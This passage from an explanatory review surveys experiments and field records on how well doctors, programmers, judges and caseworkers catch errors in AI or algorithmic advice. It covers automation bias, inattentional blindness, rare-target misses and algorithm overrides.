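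The other 42% of cases are harder to interpret. In the final block, the audio and visual cues were also deliberately mismatched, so the physicians had worse evidence to check against as well as worse advice. This may explain some of the fall from 81% to 58%. Also, 38% of the participants were still in training, and some of them may not have been able to classify the sounds even without AI.

One group of physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This technique, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, did not improve performance, though it seems an obvious way to stop people from deferring. In the final block, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. If the 48 physicians were split about evenly, each group had only about 24, so chance could account for some of the gap. Forming a view first may also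 backfire when the cues are misleading, because people then stick to their own wrong answer. The group's first answers could show how many of the errors were correctable, but the overall accuracy figures do not distinguish physicians who abandoned a right first answer from those who were wrong from the start.

### Novices and experts

If reviewers catch errors by comparing the AI's answer with what they know, reviewers who know more should catch more errors without rejecting more right answers. An experiment with mammograms (breast X-rays) allows a rough test of both predictions.

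In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had written but the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The first two columns of figures below are from the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the last two are calculated from them.

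| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Right suggestions rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% | about 0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 0.8 |

The very experienced radiologists were better at telling when the AI was wrong, not just more suspicious of it, since all three groups rejected roughly a fifth of its correct suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists changed wrong suggestions to the correct rating about as often as they changed correct suggestions to a wrong one, which is why their d′ is about zero. The true d′ values are somewhat higher, because these figures don't count radiologists who rejected a wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong rating.

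This is fairly good evidence that review works less well when the material is more novel to the reviewer. Everyone saw the same kind of images, but a difficult mammogram is more novel to someone who has read few of them. Prior knowledge helped the very experienced radiologists a good deal but didn't make them reliable. They rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, and fewer than half when it was wrong.

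The experiment can't show why the novices did so badly, because nobody rated these mammograms without a suggestion. The novices may have been unable to read the 12 images correctly, or they may have been able to and deferred to the AI anyway. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives some support for deference. It reports that the inexperienced readers were less confident in their own ratings and significantly more likely than the others to follow the system when it wrongly suggested a higher category. But low confidence may have been reasonable for people who often misread mammograms.

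The novices and the most experienced radiologists were less than three points apart when the AI's suggestions were right, but 26 points apart when they were wrong. A hospital that chose reviewers by watching its staff work with a good AI would see little difference between them until the AI made a mistake.

### Pathologists who had already answered

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI help. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's predictions on the screen. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

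Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 replaced a right answer from the first session with a wrong one after wrong advice. These errors were correctable, since the experts had already avoided them without the AI. Another 29 estimates went from wrong in the first session to right with the AI. By this count the experts lost slightly more right answers than they gained, yet their overall performance improved significantly. This is possible because the answers are percentages, and advice can bring an estimate closer to the truth without making it close enough to count as right.

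Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical research. The figure looks low beside the mammography results partly because it is the 38 cases as a share of all 560 estimates. In most of those estimates, the experts could not have made this mistake, because the AI was right or their first answer was already wrong. They must therefore have missed more than 7% of the AI errors they could have corrected. If there were 150 such errors, for example, they would have missed about 25% of them. Some of the 38 estimates might also have changed without any AI, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice.

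The experts rarely had to choose between accepting and rejecting a prediction, because they could also move part of the way towards it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first says 30%, sees an AI prediction of 50% and settles on 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Its influence grew under time pressure. Rushed experts did not abandon right answers more often, but when they did abandon one, their final estimate was further from the truth.

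Experts who move their estimate halfway toward the AI's can become more accurate even if they have checked nothing. If the expert and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging their estimates halves the expected squared error, because the errors partly cancel. But averaging also moves a correct estimate of 30% to 40% when the AI wrongly predicts 50%. An improvement in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that anyone is catching errors, since we would expect the same improvement from people who treat the AI as a second opinion about as good as their own.

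More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, and so did those who had been more confident when working alone. This resembles the mammography result but is weaker evidence of better judgement, because the measure of reliance includes both correct and incorrect advice.

### Cases where doctors know least

Novelty varies between cases as well as between doctors. In a study that *Science* published in October 2026, Microsoft compared a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. The AI and the physicians had to ask questions and order tests before they settled on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives these results:

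| | AI correct | Physicians correct | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The AI did about equally well on both sets, so its lead was larger on the very hard cases mainly because the physicians did worse on them. For a physician checking the AI's diagnosis against their own, that check would have been less reliable on the cases where the AI could help more.

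The study did not test review, because the physicians and the AI worked separately, but the accuracy figures limit how well review could do. The AI got 17 of every 100 very hard cases wrong. If we assume, very generously, that the physicians would have got all 17 right, the AI's 47-point lead implies 64 added answers, cases where the AI was right and the physicians were wrong. Review would then beat the AI alone only if physicians overrode correctable errors at least 3.8 times as often as added answers. For the emergency cases, the same calculation gives 2.7. If the physicians were no more likely to be right when the AI was wrong than at other times, the required ratios would be about 8.7 and 4.5. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people achieved a ratio of only about 1.2.

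There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a hospital. The physicians scored 36% with textbooks and internet search and 22% without them, but they were all generalists. *Better than a Doctor* (Park Jeong-min, 2026), a Korean news report, relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle such difficult cases. A specialist would probably know the answer to more of the cases the AI gets wrong and have less to learn from the ones it gets right, and both would make review more worthwhile. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that the simulation also did not establish any effect on patients, and no hospital study has done so yet.

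### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers can test whether wrong AI advice makes doctors perform worse by planting errors in it. Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to receive flawed advice, so the advice is the likely reason those doctors scored lower. It is much less clear how many errors doctors would miss in a clinic, because the researchers chose which errors to plant.

Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A mistake inserted into a sound answer may clash with the text around it. Researchers can also plant an error only where the right answer is known, and doctors often know it too. A real AI is more likely to fail on cases that are hard for everyone, like the questions in the previous section that neither the person nor the model could answer. Trials may therefore contain a larger share of errors that doctors can correct than ordinary work does, and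 doctors could do worse in practice than in the trials.

But planted errors may also be harder to spot than real ones. Researchers testing doctors have reason to choose plausible mistakes, whereas a real system sometimes makes absurd ones that anyone would reject. The mammography experiment also began with ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system before it made any errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that the experiment measured how people respond to what they think is an AI's advice, and that its figures do not carry over directly to a tool in use.

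Errors were also frequent in these trials. The advice was wrong in half of the vignettes for one group in Pakistan, in 30% of the later mammograms, in 22% of the patient messages and, by the end, for every heart sound. Doctors who see that many mistakes have more chances to become suspicious than doctors whose system fails once a month, so the trials may overstate how many errors reviewers catch in routine work. But a doctor who has used the same system for a year may have learnt where it tends to go wrong, which none of the participants had time to do.

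Finally, a wrong answer on a vignette harms no patient, so some doctors may take less care, while others may take more because they know researchers are watching. Neely expects a claims assessor or junior lawyer who approves an AI agent's work fifty times a day to do no better than the physicians in the heart-sound study. That seems likely for repetitive work, but it is a guess.

Some evidence from real consultations is less worrying. In the live trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of the patient before the appointment. The researchers did little better than chance at identifying these doctors from their notes. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans, and concluded that the doctors were not copying the AI. But nobody had planted errors, so the trial could not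 show whether the doctors would have caught any, and the notes would look much the same whether the doctors had checked the assessments carefully or barely read them. Records of overrides in routine care also come from real patients, but they seldom include the doctor's unaided answer.

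## Experiments on errors the reviewer was not looking for

The clinical trials show that doctors miss many errors, but seldom show why. A reviewer may not suspect a particular kind of error and so never look for it. Or the reviewer may look in the right place but lack the knowledge to recognize the error. The reviewer may also make too little effort, by skimming the output or not paying attention.

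Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time. If reviewers find an error after being told what kind to look for, they knew enough to recognise it but didn't suspect it was there. If they still miss it, they probably lacked the knowledge. If higher pay or fewer distractions help, the problem was effort. Some of the most informative experiments involve no AI, because psychologists were studying missed tumours and weapons long before anyone reviewed language model output.

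### Things in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible while attention is on another task. Drew, Võ and Wolfe tested 24 radiologists for it in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). The radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, and the last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 didn't notice the gorilla, and eye-tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

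Radiologists have no reason to look for gorillas, so Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, tested them with abnormalities that matter to patients. Fifty radiologists marked nodules on a series of chest scans. The last scan, from a real patient, also contained swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 cm across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. When asked afterwards whether the scan showed signs of breast cancer, 33 of the 50 (66%) said no. Fifteen (30%) had not noticed the lymph nodes.

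Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan to 30 other radiologists and asked them to tick the abnormalities they could see on a short list that included a breast mass. Only one of the 30 (3%) missed the mass, and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. Evidently, almost any radiologist could recognise the mass when prompted to consider it. This is the clearest evidence that radiologists can miss an obvious finding solely because they don't suspect it. The comparison was not randomised, and the radiologists with the list worked online and read two scans instead of seven, but these differences are unlikely to explain a fall in the miss rate from 66% to 3%.

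The radiologists who missed the mass had practised for about as long as those who saw it, and chest specialists did no better than others. *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, against 62% of novices, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), which hid a gorilla in a fingerprint, professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version. Robson and Tangen suggest that experts have learnt to filter out whatever is irrelevant to the match.

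This seems to conflict with the mammography experiment, in which very experienced radiologists rejected wrong suggestions far more often than inexperienced ones. But those radiologists were rating the very thing the suggestion had got wrong. Expertise helps people answer the question they were asked, but it doesn't seem to make them consider others. A radiologist checking whether the nodules an AI marked are real is also answering a narrow question, and may be just as likely to miss a breast mass the AI didn't mark.

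### Rare targets

People also miss things they know to look for if those things seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Specialists are affected too. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of a set of breast cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a session where it was common. The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that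 appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

The specialists found most of the missed cancers when cancer was common, so ignorance can't explain the misses. They probably happened partly because people become less ready to report something they rarely see. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven changes to the task that Wolfe and colleagues later tried. Neither having two people search together nor forcing them to answer more slowly helped. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, raised the detection rate, but they also raised the number of false alarms. The searchers may simply have lowered their threshold for reporting a target, like the stricter reviewer in the earlier table.

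*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also tested extra targets with feedback. Adding these targets reduced misses for targets of the same kind, but had little effect on misses for other kinds.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the missed rare targets to lapses of attention, which supports the effort explanation. When targets are rare, people may both expect them less and concentrate less.

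These findings are another reason to doubt that reviewers would keep correcting the same share of an AI's errors as it improves. If reviewing text or code is like searching images, reviewers would correct a smaller share of a stronger AI's errors simply because those errors are rarer.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

In *Less Is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review code that contained security vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve their chances further, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in that code. Many of these developers must have known enough to recognise the problem and needed only a prompt to look for it.

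A colleague's comment can have a similar effect. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli gave 85 developers code to review, in some cases with an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug. Developers who saw a comment about a type of bug that reviewers don't normally consider were more likely to find another bug of that type. A comment about a type they usually consider made no difference, presumably because they were already looking for it. The comments didn't make developers noticeably worse at finding other kinds of bug.

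Expecting errors in general seems to help much less. Academic peer reviewers know that their job is to find faults. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a slight effect.

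Reviewers most often found the biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which is a standard thing to check in a clinical trial. That fits the explanation that reviewers find the errors they are looking for, but the experiment can't rule out others. Some reviewers may not have understood the subtler errors. Others may have stopped reading closely once they had found enough to reject the paper, in which case the averages understate how many errors they could have found.

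### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded how far people got towards finding and fixing errors in an AI agent's code. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six short tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect, one that the tests did not catch, in the other two. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

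In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance would not be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 silent defects. The table shows how many participants reached each stage and what happened to the rest.

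| Stage | Cases | Cases that stopped before this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 | 6 relied on the tests alone |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 made only general checks |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 investigated a different risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
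| Fixed it | 26 | 4 did not manage to fix it |

Participants fixed another two defects without first examining a specific risk, which brings the total to 28 out of 71 (39%).

Of the 43 failures, only six involved no extra checking. In nine, participants had exposed the defect but misread the evidence or could not repair the code, which suggests a lack of knowledge. In the other 28, the largest group, participants did check, but not for the thing that was wrong. They typically reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work, though an agent's review of its own work is not an independent check.

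Those 28 failures could have any of the three causes. For example, a beginner might not know which test to run, and an expert might not bother to run it. Knowledge mattered to some extent: self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

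Effort is harder to judge. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, but some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the defect. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more work.

Some evidence suggests that suspicion helps too. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and many learnt that code they had approved was wrong. They fixed 28% of the silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to make extra checks (about 92% in the first round and 91% in the second), but they recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. One participant said the results made them think there might be a trap in the questions. But participants had also had more practice by then, and the study had no comparison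 group without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the tasks.

Any such suspicion may fade quickly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. This is a weak result, because only six people saw the tasks in the second order, and participants overall fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

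Participants rarely suspected that they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation that asked reviewers to escalate only the cases they felt unsure about would therefore have missed most of these defects.

### Looking and still not seeing

People in the next experiment often misjudged answers even though they had the rules in front of them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure, such as the company's direct emissions in 2020, that an AI had supposedly extracted from it but the researchers had written. Participants had to say whether each figure was correct. The share of errors they caught depended heavily on the type of error.

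| What was wrong with the figure | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or category of emissions | 77% |
| Broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure | 31% |

The rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. They required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be in tonnes. People could find a wrong digit just by comparing two numbers, but to apply the rules they had to understand what the table was measuring.

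Skimming doesn't seem to explain the 31%. In one table, the AI's figure was correct, but seeing this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted it. People who were accepting figures without checking them would have accepted this one too, so most participants must have looked at it and reached the wrong conclusion. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants also made no difference to accuracy, although the bonus was only £0.75. With so few tables, the exact percentages may reflect the particular examples, but the contrast is large. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments for the knowledge explanation, and it shows that a lack of knowledge can lead people to reject correct figures as well as miss errors.

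Beck and colleagues also tried to influence how suspicious participants were by making the first three figures all wrong for half of them and all right for the other half. This had no measurable effect on how people judged the remaining seven. Unlike the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, who saw their results, these participants were not told whether their first three answers were correct, so those who missed the errors had no reason to become suspicious.

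Participants who had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged an error flagged fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it. This small amount of extra work made people less willing to object but hardly changed how well they told right from wrong, which is evidence that effort affects the threshold for rejecting output.

The researchers measured attitudes to AI in about 1,200 of the participants a week beforehand. Those with a more negative attitude caught more of the errors and were more accurate. Beck and colleagues present scepticism as an advantage, but four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. When most of the output is wrong, people who reject more of it will score higher even if their judgement is no better, and these sceptics also rejected more correct figures. If the AI had been right 95% of the time,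 the same attitude might have lowered their accuracy.

### Errors that differ from the reviewer's own answer

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first watched 12 videos and scored each themselves, from 1 to 5, on ten qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores contained planted errors.

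Each planted error moved the AI's score by at least two points. The table counts an error as caught if the expert rated their agreement at 1 or 2 out of 5. By the same measure, experts wrongly objected to 10% of the AI's sound scores, which is the false-alarm rate used to calculate d′ in the last column.

| Size of the planted error | Caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.1 |
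| 4 points | 55% | 1.4 |

The experts were clearly better than chance and better at spotting large errors than small ones, as one would expect if they compared the AI's score with the one they had already given, because a larger error usually leaves a larger difference. But they missed even errors of four points, the full width of the scale, nearly half the time. The experts often disagreed in their first scores, so some may have already been close to the planted score and seen nothing to object to.

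The experts changed their own scores in only 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was sound. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it, but an expert who rejects the AI's score and keeps their own has already done the right thing. The low figure for sound scores is more troubling, because those scores could have corrected some of the experts' mistakes.

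The planted errors did not test specialist knowledge, because the researchers had excluded any that required facts from outside the video, but an unplanned result did. In one video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator said that DNA is copied in a stage called prophase I. It is actually copied before division begins. The AI pointed this out, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. If the AI had also approved the explanation, none of them would have had grounds to object.

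The AI's comment was a valuable added answer and was easy to check. It named a specific claim, which an expert who had never studied biology could look up in a textbook within minutes. Experts needed to know biology to find the error, but not to confirm it. Dong and colleagues count at most 16 cases in which the AI may have noticed something the experts as a group had overlooked.

### The label "AI"

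The experiments so far do not show whether people review AI output differently from a colleague's work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A list on the screen showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, which deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw an exercise with only one right answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

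| | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Mark too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought an AI had given it. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.3 points, or about 22%. It had no significant effect on corrections to the lenient mark. So people do not consistently defer to AI more or less than to colleagues.

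The teachers didn't need specialist knowledge to see the error, because the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Yet even those who thought they were checking a colleague ended up 1.4 or 1.9 points away from the fair mark on average, so most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI. Some may have made too little effort, settling near the 5 on the screen without adding up the answers. Others may have disagreed that each answer deserved the same credit, in which case the researchers' "fair" mark was not the only reasonable one.

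Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect on harsh marks to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. The evidence for this is weak, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and on average teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both the harsh and the lenient case. Random assignment establishes that the label changed how teachers marked, but not why.

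### Errors people found without a prompt

Reviewers do catch some problems they did not already suspect. Of the 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules, 17 noticed the breast mass and 35 noticed the swollen lymph nodes, which may have been closer to what they expected to find in a patient with lung cancer. Participants fixed 10 of the 36 silent defects in the first round of *Looks Fine to Me*, before any of them had seen their results. In the emissions tables, people caught 82% of the wrong digits without being told which figures were wrong.

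Checks that the reviewer was going to make anyway would expose many of these errors. Participants who compared the AI's figure with the table would notice a wrong digit even if they did not expect one, but the comparison would not reveal that a correctly copied figure covered only part of the company. Reviewers need some other reason to look for errors that their usual checks would not expose.

A reviewer can find that reason in the task description. One participant in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues noticed that the supplied example never tested the requirement that the program treat capital and small letters alike. The participant tested it, and the program failed. The participant found the error by noticing an untested requirement, without having to guess what mistake the agent was likely to make.

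## Overrides of algorithms in hospitals, courts and child welfare

Participants in an experiment usually know only what the researchers show them. At work, a social worker may have just spoken to a child's teacher, and a doctor may remember that a patient took the same drug last year without trouble. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, argues that experiments with online crowdworkers miss this knowledge. Workplace records of overrides capture its effects. They also cover decisions by experienced staff, with real stakes and errors that researchers did not plant.

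But the records don't include what would have happened under the other choice. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. Managers also rarely assign advice at random, so the cases where staff override a system may differ from the rest in ways nobody recorded.

Economists call what a person knows and the system doesn't "private information". One simple reading of the records is that overrides help when they rest on private information and hurt when the reviewer only interprets the system's information differently. Private information gives reviewers something to check the output against. Without it, reviewers who are less accurate than the system tend to introduce more errors than they correct, as the earlier formula showed.

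### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to predict whether a child would enter care or be the subject of another report. It displayed a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of entering care reached 18, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

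Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so the score left out parts of a family's history. The fault was discovered only some time after the launch. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores that workers had seen. Most of the original scores were correct or close, but some were badly wrong.

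| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |
| All reports labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Reports labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

If workers had simply followed the score, they would have investigated the same share of reports in the first two rows. The extra investigations seem justified. When workers investigated a report whose score of 11–15 was too low, the agency took on the case more than half the time, compared with 15% for the other reports in that range.

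Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They overrode 43% of the mistaken "mandatory" labels, compared with 34% of all such labels. Below the highest scores, there was little sign that they corrected overestimates. The need for a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some of them.

It seems unlikely that workers caught the low scores only because they ignored the tool altogether, since the share of the highest-risk reports they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% after it. Yet workers investigated about the same share of these reports whatever score was on the screen, even when the displayed risk of entering care was more than 12 points too low. It is hard to see how the tool could have caused the rise if its score made no difference.

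Hindsight may be part of the explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores from later records, which might, for example, list a different adult as the suspected abuser. If investigations added such details, the reports that workers chose to investigate would tend to get higher recalculated scores, making workers look better at spotting underestimates than they were. The researchers think these changes mattered less than the values wrongly set to zero, but their comparison includes both.

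Even with that doubt, this is the best evidence that people can catch errors nobody warned them about. The errors arose naturally, the decisions affected real children, and the difference between 30% and 60% is large. Workers had heard the call, which the tool had no access to, and could read the family history in the database that the tool had missed. This information would have given them reasons to worry even if they didn't suspect a fault in the tool.

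The conditions were favourable, though. These workers had learnt to make the decision before there was a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The tool also didn't explain its scores. If it had listed its inputs, workers might have noticed the fault, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the file. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, unlike the workers in Allegheny.

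A randomised trial in another American county supports the Allegheny result. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of child-protection workers access to a similar score for a random selection of reported families. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children in those families than among the others. The teams did not carry out more investigations overall, or investigate more of the high-scoring children. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score, which summed up the family's past, freed them to discuss what it left out, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed.

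Grimon and Mills estimate that these teams also did better than the algorithm would have done alone. That comparison relies on modelling, because legal and practical obstacles prevented the algorithm from making any decisions alone.

### Bail judges

Judges who override a risk score in bail decisions mostly do worse than the score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm scored the risk that each defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and recommended release or detention. The law allowed the judges to consider only these risks. They overrode 18% of the recommendations overall and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

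A judge might override the algorithm because she assesses the risk differently, or only because she is willing to release more people. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

difference = M − A

M is the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the defendants the judge released. A is what the rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, starting with those at lowest risk. If M − A is positive, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

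The researchers could observe M but not A, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges kept in jail. They estimated A by comparing judges. The judges worked on a rota and took whatever cases came up on their shift, so they all saw similar defendants, and some of them released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates across the judges and extended the line to the point at which a judge would release everyone below that score. This gave an estimate of misconduct among all of those defendants. They repeated the process for other scores to estimate A at each release rate.

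By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, although the margin of error on that figure is wide.

The researchers could not reliably tell from the data which individual judges were good, so they split the judges into those who were very likely worse than the algorithm and the rest. The two groups had similar experience and politics, and overrode the algorithm about equally often. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

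Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. When a model predicted each group's decisions from those inputs alone, the predicted decisions led to almost identical misconduct rates. The better judges' actual decisions turned out better than their predicted ones, and the weaker judges' turned out worse. The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information outside those inputs.

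But the two groups had much the same private information. Judges usually made up their minds before the hearing, based on a report that included details the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, though neither fact did much to predict misconduct. They gave too little weight to concerns noted by court staff, which did predict it. After a case in which someone on pretrial release was charged with a new serious violent crime, the weaker judges became 5.6 percentage points less likely to release unrelated defendants over the next four shifts, while the better judges did not react. So private information can make overrides worse if the person doesn't know which parts of it matter.

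Angelova and colleagues reached much of this conclusion by elimination. The algorithm's inputs and the extra details in the reports together explained only about one point of the weaker group's 3.5-point shortfall against the algorithm, and almost none of the better group's 1.5-point advantage. The researchers attribute the rest to private information they could not observe. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, calls this evidence suggestive because the study covered so few judges.

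Judges may also follow or override advice for reasons unrelated to the case. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because it made leniency less risky for the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges seeking re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed.

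### Medication alerts

Many hospitals use software that warns doctors when they order a risky drug, dose or combination. These systems follow fixed rules and long predate language models, but there are plenty of records of their use. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. Pharmacists and doctors who later examined the overrides judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate.

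"Appropriate" here means that the decision looked reasonable given guidelines and the patient's notes. This is an opinion rather than a measure of the outcome, but it does seem to correlate with harm. Poly and colleagues report 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

Doctors' most common reasons for overriding alerts were that the patient had tolerated the drug before and that they would monitor the patient. Past tolerance is private information if the software didn't take it into account. Monitoring is a way to manage the risk and gives no reason to think the alert was wrong.

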